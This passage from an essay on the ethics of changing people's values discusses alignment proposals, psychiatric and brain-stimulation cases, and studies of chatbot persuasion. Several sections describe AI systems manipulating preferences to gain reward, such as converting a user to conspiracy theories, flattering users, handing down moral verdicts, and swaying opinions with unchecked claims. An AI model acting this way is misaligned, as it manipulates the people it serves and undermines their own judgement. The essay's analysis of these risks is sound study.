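where E(*v*) is the score it expects by its new values after the change, and E(*u*) is the score it would have expected by its old values without the change. If these are 80 and 50, the system expects 80 − 80 + 50 = 50 after the change, exactly what it would have expected without it. It therefore gains nothing by causing the change or by preventing it.

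A designer could try something similar with the travel assistant, by deducting 105 points and adding 20 whenever it changed a customer's wish. The assistant would then gain nothing by persuading her, but it would have no reason to avoid persuading her either. Armstrong's method removes a motive for manipulation without relying on the endorsement test or the history test, but the programmers still have to specify which changes of values are legitimate. He also acknowledged that his system would sacrifice anything it was going to value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

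### Eight rules for changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines AI systems that change people's preferences. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100, but it converts him, and he scores each later one at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then *n* rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100(*n* − 1) in total, which is positive whenever *n* is more than 2. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two rounds ahead.

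Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing the values by which to score a system's actions, and found a problem with each:

| Values used to score the actions | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person holds at each moment | The system can gain by making her easier to please |
| Those she holds at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she holds at the start | The system may block good changes, or make her miserable later |
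| Those she would have held without the system | The system can't help her improve on that path |
| Those she holds at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Those she holds now, looking one step ahead | Some manipulation pays off at once |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
| Every set she could come to hold | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

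Scoring by the values people hold at each moment is close to Bykvist's view of prudence, and Bob's case shows how a system could exploit it. Scoring by final values resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

Using a person's initial values carries risks, although it seems safer. A therapy chatbot that did so might keep encouraging whatever unhealthy patterns of thought its client arrived with, even if he would later have come to question them. Using initial values can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that served his initial values would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

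Looking only one step ahead does not prevent manipulation either, because clickbait attracts people immediately and costs the system their trust only later.

The rule in the table's last row is in effect an endorsement test. The system may act only if every person she could become would find the results at least as good as if it had done nothing. This rules out the composer's drug, because the nurse's life is much worse by the composer's prior values. But it would also stop a system from introducing the slave owner to the abolitionists.

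Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Bob might be a recluse who dreads company until the system coaxes him into a choir he comes to love. His scores could still be −100 at first and 100 afterwards. So we can't judge from the numbers alone whether the influence was legitimate. We also need to know how Bob changed, or whether what he came to value is good.

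### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is a well-known attempt to find one set of values that a system could safely serve. It proposes that an extremely powerful AI should be guided by what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky extended this idea from facts to values. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, we should ask what he would want as that person.

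As precautions, Yudkowsky said the AI should act only on wishes that many people would strongly share, and should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's predicted wishes diverged, it should leave their options open. He also warned against using the idea in everyday life, because human beings are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that person's decision should be final.

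This is an idealised endorsement test. People's present attitudes matter too, since Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to determine which of their desires the AI takes into account. But people's values change as they grow wiser, so the AI has to predict those changes, and somebody has to decide which of them are legitimate. Fred may want different things after ten imagined years in a monastery than after ten in the army. An idealised endorsement test therefore seems to need a history test as well.

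LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: such a system would be very hard to build, and people's values might never converge. It also says that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

### Keeping control of the change

The AI researcher Nora Ammann judges whether a value change is legitimate mainly by how it came about. She argues in *The Value Change Problem* that AI systems must neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Her argument, which also appears in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, has three premises: human values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen.

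For Ammann, legitimacy depends largely on how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. One goes to concerts because he suspects the music has something he can't yet hear. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. A third watches whatever a video site recommends until jazz becomes an obsession. This last case falls between the other two, because nobody forced him but the company's software may have exploited his weaknesses to keep him watching.

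This test would rule out a button that made everyone on Earth peaceful overnight, however good the result, because nobody could stop the change halfway. Persson and Savulescu would find that hard to accept if the alternative were a catastrophe. The test also needs an exception for people who deliberately give up control for a while. A drinker who checks himself into a locked clinic for a month can't stop the treatment halfway, but he is still directing it because he chose to be locked in.

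A history test also requires evidence about why people changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices recurred in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult.

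Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore changes that come from tiredness or inattention, which is a kind of history test. They found that some participants took fewer factors into account as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. But a record of choices doesn't show why people made them. A participant who stops considering how much the patients drink may have decided that it is unfair to hold drinking against them, or may just want to finish the survey.

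People's judgement can also change without anyone intending it. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine hospitals where junior radiologists learn from scans annotated by an AI system, while senior ones gradually lose skills they no longer practise. The doctors confirm the system's suggestions, the system learns from their confirmations, and fewer people remain who could catch its mistakes. Trivedi and colleagues want designers to preserve human agency, but their subject is how people and AI systems adapt to one another, and they don't propose a test for legitimate changes in values. A junior radiologist may sincerely approve of the way she reads scans, so her training would pass an endorsement test. She could still have a complaint under a history test, because she might have refused the training if she had known it would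 leave her less able to disagree with the system.

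## What happened to people whose mood or values were changed

The composer's drug and the dean's brainwashers are invented, so philosophers can give them whatever effects suit their arguments. Doctors have changed the moods of real people, sometimes against their will, and a few researchers have tried to change what people desire or think is right. These cases are much harder to interpret, partly because many of the people lost contact before anyone could ask them how things had gone.

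### Patients treated against their will

Soft paternalists can defend compulsory psychiatric treatment by saying that acute illness keeps patients from seeing that they need help. If so, many patients should come to agree with the decision to treat them once the acute phase has passed.

Researchers in England interviewed 778 patients detained at 22 hospitals between 2003 and 2005, first in the first week and then, for the 396 they could reach, a year later. A parallel project recruited 2,326 patients in eleven European countries and followed up after one month and three months. In both studies, patients rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and researchers counted any score above 5 as approval.

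| | Time since admission | People who answered | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eleven countries** | 1 month | 1,732 | 55% |
| **Eleven countries** | 3 months | 1,497 | 63% |
| **England** | 1 year | 396 | 40% |

At three months, approval ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and neither the patients' diagnoses nor their symptom severity explained the gap. About 11% of the European patients gave a score of exactly 5, neither approving of the admission nor thinking it wrong, and roughly a quarter rated it more wrong than right.

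The English figure could be far from the true share because so many people dropped out. Of the 778 people first interviewed, 396 gave the last interview, and about 158 of those approved. The share of the original 778 who approved would be 20% if everyone who missed the last interview disapproved, and 69% if they all approved. Both percentages leave out the half of eligible patients who never gave a first interview.

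The composer's second dose raised the more basic doubt that a treatment may itself produce the approval people later give it. One result counts a little against this. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, an analysis of the European patients who answered at three months, compared the 556 whom staff had medicated by force with the other 797. If the drugs produced approval, we might expect more of it among those medicated by force, but 57.7% of them approved, compared with 64.6% of the others. The comparison is weak because many of the others probably took similar drugs without being forced, and because people may resent the force whatever the drug does to their opinions.

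Approval can also mean different things. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of a group of South African patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. The same hospital could therefore pass or fail a test of whether people are better off "as judged by themselves", depending on the wording. Katsakou and her colleagues asked English patients for their reasons. Those who thought the admission was wrong said that something less coercive would have been enough, and felt that the admission permanently threatened their independence. Some patients with mixed views thought they had needed treatment and that the hospital had prevented further harm, but they objected to being forced, much as Kant or Feinberg would.

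In the English results, patients who had been functioning better when they arrived were less likely to approve a year later. This fits soft paternalism quite well, because their refusals were the most likely to have been competent, so a soft paternalist should expect them to go on objecting. Another explanation may be that people who remember a terrible breakdown find it easier to see why somebody stepped in.

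None of this shows that compulsory treatment made the patients better off, since there was no comparison group of similar people whose refusals doctors respected. Hostility is at least a measure that does not depend on patients' approval, and *Suicidality and Hostility following Involuntary Hospital Treatment* reports that it fell substantially in every country. At the Bulgarian site, 64.7% of patients were at least moderately hostile on admission, compared with 7.3% of those assessed three months later. But hospitals detain people at their worst, and some would have calmed down anyway.

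### What the rats wanted

Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment measured how often rats pressed a lever that sent current into their brains. It did not measure pleasure. One rat, with an electrode in the septal area near the front of the brain, pressed its lever about 7,500 times in twelve hours and almost stopped when the experimenters disconnected the current. The current clearly kept it pressing, but hedonists and their critics have both gone further and treated the rats as a model of pure pleasure.

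In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day with two levers, one that delivered food and one that sent electric current to their brains. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept choosing the current and starved.

The American neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent much of his career studying the difference between *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, and *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so he could use their faces to measure liking. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, the rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved even with food in front of them. They still licked their lips as usual when given sugar water by mouth. In another experiment, he and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to make rats eat greedily, but the rats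 showed no extra sign of enjoying the food and, if anything, seemed to like it less.

If Berridge is right, a rat pressing the lever may be closer to Parfit's addict than to an animal in bliss. The rat would then be a less awkward example for hedonists, who needn't say that it has a wonderful life. It would also be harder to tell whether a plan to make people happy had worked. An official who saw citizens queueing for a new drug might conclude that they enjoyed it, when it had only made them want more.

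A 2003 mouse experiment by Berridge's group supports the earlier doubt about Pearce's plan to multiply dopamine cells. Mice bred to have extra dopamine went after sweet rewards harder than ordinary mice did, but showed no more liking for the taste. Injecting opioids into a small part of the brain's reward pathway does increase liking in rats.

### The patient who asked to be a little happier

Unlike rats, people can say how they feel. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in a patient's brain and connect them to a battery under the skin. Lone Frank describes an unusual case in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When he came in for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked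 him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | About normal | About normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the man asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage, because he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and told him that a person's mood should have room to rise and fall with events. The patient gave in. After a while he stopped coming to his check-ups, and nobody knows what became of him.

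This case reverses the usual dispute, because the man wanted the happiness and the doctor withheld it, partly for the man's own good. Feinberg would say that Synofzik did not violate the man's sovereignty, because consent permits others to act but does not oblige them to. But Synofzik's reason was close to Nozick's, that happiness ought to respond to how things are going, and it is fair to ask why the doctor's view of a good life should outrank the patient's. In a 2012 article on the case, Synofzik and two colleagues objected that nobody had shown that raising a healthy person's mood is beneficial, that too much stimulation can cause mania, and that the treatment is very expensive. They did not claim that raising a healthy person's mood is wrong in itself.

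A hedonist can take some encouragement from the 4-volt setting, where a miserable man rated himself as happy as his scale allowed. But at 5 volts most of his anxiety came back, so the agent in the water would need a very exact dose, presumably a different one for each drinker. His ratings also covered only minutes at each setting, so they don't show whether he would have stayed that happy for a month or how he would have spent his time.

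Nautilus also recounts a 1986 case that went badly. A middle-aged American woman had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. She found the sensation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and developed a sore on the finger she used. Her family eventually pressed her to get help. We can't tell how much she was enjoying herself by the end, and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking is a reason not to assume that she was.

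Helen Mayberg, an American neurologist who pioneered the treatment for depression, thinks doctors should aim lower. She told Frank that she lifts her patients "from minus 10 to 0", and that the rest is up to them. According to *Losing Meaning*, some patients on deep brain stimulation have reported feeling alienated or "like a robot", though researchers disagree about how common such changes are and whether the stimulation causes them. Another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder was delighted with her stimulator even though it had not reduced her symptoms, and her doctors had to decide whether to count the treatment as a failure.

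### A woman who feels almost no pain or anxiety

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, may be the nearest thing to one of Pearce's happy descendants. In her mid-sixties she needed hardly any painkillers after a hand operation that usually causes a great deal of pain. Her hip had already worn away badly without her noticing. The anaesthetist referred her to geneticists in London, and Abdella Habib, James Cox and their colleagues published her case in 2019.

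She has two genetic changes that reduce the activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts somewhat like cannabis. One of the changes is common, but the other was new to science. Her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide, and she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

Her life seems to contain most of the things an objective-list theorist considers good for a person. She married, brought up children and worked for years with people who had learning disabilities. When another driver forced her car off the road, she got out calmly and comforted him because he was shaking. Her case challenges critics who expect people without anxiety to be idle or cold.

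But she has often burned herself and realised only when she smelled it. She lost the use of a hip, and someone in pain would have seen a doctor much sooner. She also forgets words and loses things, which may be another effect of the same genes. Pearce's arithmetic depends on a burn still feeling worse than everything else, and she may not feel a burn at all. Her case therefore supports his claim that a person can flourish with very little suffering, but not his claim that something pleasanter can serve the same purpose as pain.

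We also can't tell from her kindness to a shaken driver whether she would be afraid for a sick child, which is what the contented father's daughter wanted to know about him.

Cameron is also only one person, and geneticists heard of her because she had lived to her sixties in good spirits. They would probably never have heard of somebody with the same genes who died at twenty of an untreated infection. Nobody altered Cameron, who has been this way all her life, so she didn't lose any fears or griefs that she had once thought worth having.

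Reproducing Cameron's condition in other people would be hard. In 2023, members of the same group reported that the rarer mutation turns down the FAAH gene, but in cells from Cameron's skin they also found 797 other genes that were more active than usual and 348 that were less active, some of them linked to mood and wound healing. Drugs that simply block the FAAH enzyme have had disappointing results so far. One did no better than a placebo for arthritic knees in a 2012 trial. Another killed a volunteer in France in 2016 and injured several more, probably through effects unrelated to FAAH.

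### An attempt to change a man's orientation

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, tried to use pleasure to change what a man desired. In 1972 he and Charles Moan reported on a patient they called B-19, a 24-year-old gay man who was depressed and had considered suicide. They put electrodes in the septal area of his brain and gave him a button that activated them. In one three-hour session he pressed it about 1,500 times, and he protested when they disconnected him.

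Heath and Moan then combined the stimulation with a film of a man and a woman having sex. When the patient began to show interest in women, they hired a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory while they recorded his brain activity. They counted the experiment as a success. Eleven months later, he told them he had been having an affair with a woman and had also had sex with men twice.

This was an abuse, although Heath presented it as treatment. Whatever the patient agreed to, he was a suicidal young man in a psychiatrist's care, at a time when the profession classed homosexuality as a disorder and Louisiana law made it a crime. The American Psychiatric Association dropped that classification the following year. He needed help with his depression, but the people responsible for treating him had decided that his homosexuality was part of the problem.

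Sexual orientation isn't quite a value in the way a love of music is, but whom a person can fall in love with strongly affects what he comes to care about, and Heath meant the change to be permanent. The case therefore bears on Mill's argument about who knows a person's good. Heath was confident, well qualified and in agreement with most of his colleagues, and he would have put his own *p* well above 80% in the calculation of how sure an imposer must be. Better data would not have corrected his error, because the standard by which he measured improvement was itself a prejudice.

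Even if the patient had thanked the doctor, the method would have failed the history test, because it acted on him without giving him a reason to live differently. It is doubtful that his orientation changed at all. His affair with a woman shows only his behavior, and he reported it to the doctor, who wanted to hear it. Berridge has also questioned whether the electrode gave him much pleasure. It aroused him and made him want to press the button again, as we would expect if it acted mainly on wanting rather than pleasure.

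### Who people think is left after a moral change

Whether the composer is still herself after taking her drug depends partly on which changes turn someone into a different person. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked ordinary people about this in five experiments, published in 2014. In one, participants read about a man who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident. Some read that he had lost his memories, others that he could no longer recognise objects, and others that he had lost his moral conscience. In another, participants considered hypothetical drugs that each permanently changed one feature of a person's mind. Participants consistently thought that changes in moral character did most to make someone a different person. Memory mattered too, especially memories of other people, while changes in perception mattered about as little as changes to the body.

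A year later, Strohminger and Nichols questioned 248 relatives and carers of people with degenerative diseases. Those caring for someone with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages sympathy and honesty, were the most likely to say the patient no longer seemed like the same person. Change in moral character predicted this much better than memory loss.

On this evidence, most people would probably say that the composer survives, because she gives up her ruling passion but is no less honest or kind than before. They might be less sure about a ruthless landlord who drinks the kindness agent, since it changes the traits they consider most essential. However, Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that the direction of change matters. People who read about a kind man who became cruel after a brain injury were more inclined to say that he was a different person than people who read about a cruel man who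 became kind.

Advocates of moral enhancement might welcome that result, because it suggests that people would recognise the improved landlord as himself. It should also make everyone more cautious about using these judgements as evidence of who survives. It is hard to see why a change for the worse would end a person's existence if an equally large change for the better would not. Perhaps people who say "he isn't the same man" are mostly expressing dismay. Parfit's nobleman may have been doing that when he asked his wife to regard his later self as somebody else.

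### Chatbots and moral judgements

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, far more than have brain surgery. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five minutes of conversation could change people's moral judgements. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. After four of the scenarios, a chatbot discussed the case with them. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed it to argue for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. After the other four, a chatbot discussed a harmless topic, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each scenario again straight afterwards, and 47 did so again about two weeks later.

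| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people)** | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| **Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people)** | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| **Harmless conversation (47 people)** | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

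A more serious problem with the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway. Suppose a woman's settled view of the manager is a 5, but her answers vary between 3 and 7. If she first says 7, the chatbot argues for leniency, and her next answer will probably be lower whatever it says. The harmless conversations do not obviously correct for this, because they are averaged across people with high and low first answers, whose drifts cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. An experiment that chose the chatbot's direction at random would make the result much easier to trust.

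Even if the whole effect is real, the title claims too much. Someone who rates nepotism at 7 instead of 7.5 still cares about the same things. She may have learned of a consideration she hadn't thought of, which would change her beliefs rather than her values. The shift in ratings also hardly affected how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, as we might expect it to if their values had changed.

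The researchers infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, because people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like him. If participants did not notice, they had no chance to resist, so the shift looks doubtful under a history test even where it passes an endorsement test.

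### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary chatbot use, where the chatbot mostly has no secret instructions about users' morals. The researchers used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading users' messages directly. Among other things, they looked for the potential for "value judgment distortion", which arises when people let the chatbot make their moral judgements for them.

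Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the paper's four authors, estimates that severe cases occur in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. Typically, a user described a quarrel with a partner and asked who was in the wrong, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or told the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom argued with them.

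These are cases of potential harm. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in the main sample in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. They rightly don't treat this as good news, because their method could detect such a change only if the user came back and expressed regret in the same conversation. It would miss a woman who had come to share Claude's idea of what a partner owes her and saw nothing to regret.

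The ratings are also uncertain because another version of Claude made them. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, two random ratings would be that close about 63% of the time.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval fell below average where there were signs that people had acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really theirs. But users who had taken on false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated the conversations favourably. Approval was therefore least informative about whether a change was legitimate when the chatbot had misled people most thoroughly, although users who choose to rate conversations may not be typical.

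Most of these users chose to ask, unlike somebody who drinks drugged water. They resemble a client who asks a therapist for help and gets a ruling. Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover their own values, and that even a well-meaning chatbot disempowers them if it substitutes its judgement for theirs. But they accept that deference isn't always disempowering. A man who knows he is unfair when angry may be acting on his own values when he asks somebody else to judge.

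### How long persuasion lasts

Two weeks is a short time for judging whether a change lasts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, AI systems competed with members of the public, professional canvassers and champion debaters to change people's minds in typed conversations. On questions of British policy, the AI systems shifted opinions more than any of the human groups, including debaters who had practised against them.

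When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Accuracy made little difference to its success, and people could barely tell when their partner was making false claims. Someone who changes her mind because of 37 claims she has no time to check has received reasons, as a legitimate method requires, but has had little opportunity to weigh them.

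Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants gave their opinions again. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale just after the conversation to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the last experiment, AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers did. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

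One conversation is very different from the composer's drug. About six sevenths of the change wore off in under a year, and the change was in policy opinions, which usually shift more easily than what people value for its own sake. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on people who talk to the same chatbot every day for years.

People can also partly protect themselves if they know that something is influencing them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they learned that it was trying to, even though more than 95% of its claims met the researchers' standard of accuracy. Christman's history test depends on whether people would resist an influence if they noticed it, and this finding is some evidence that they would resist part of this one. But a warning may not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a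 biased AI writing assistant shifted people's views on social issues even after the researchers had told them about the bias.
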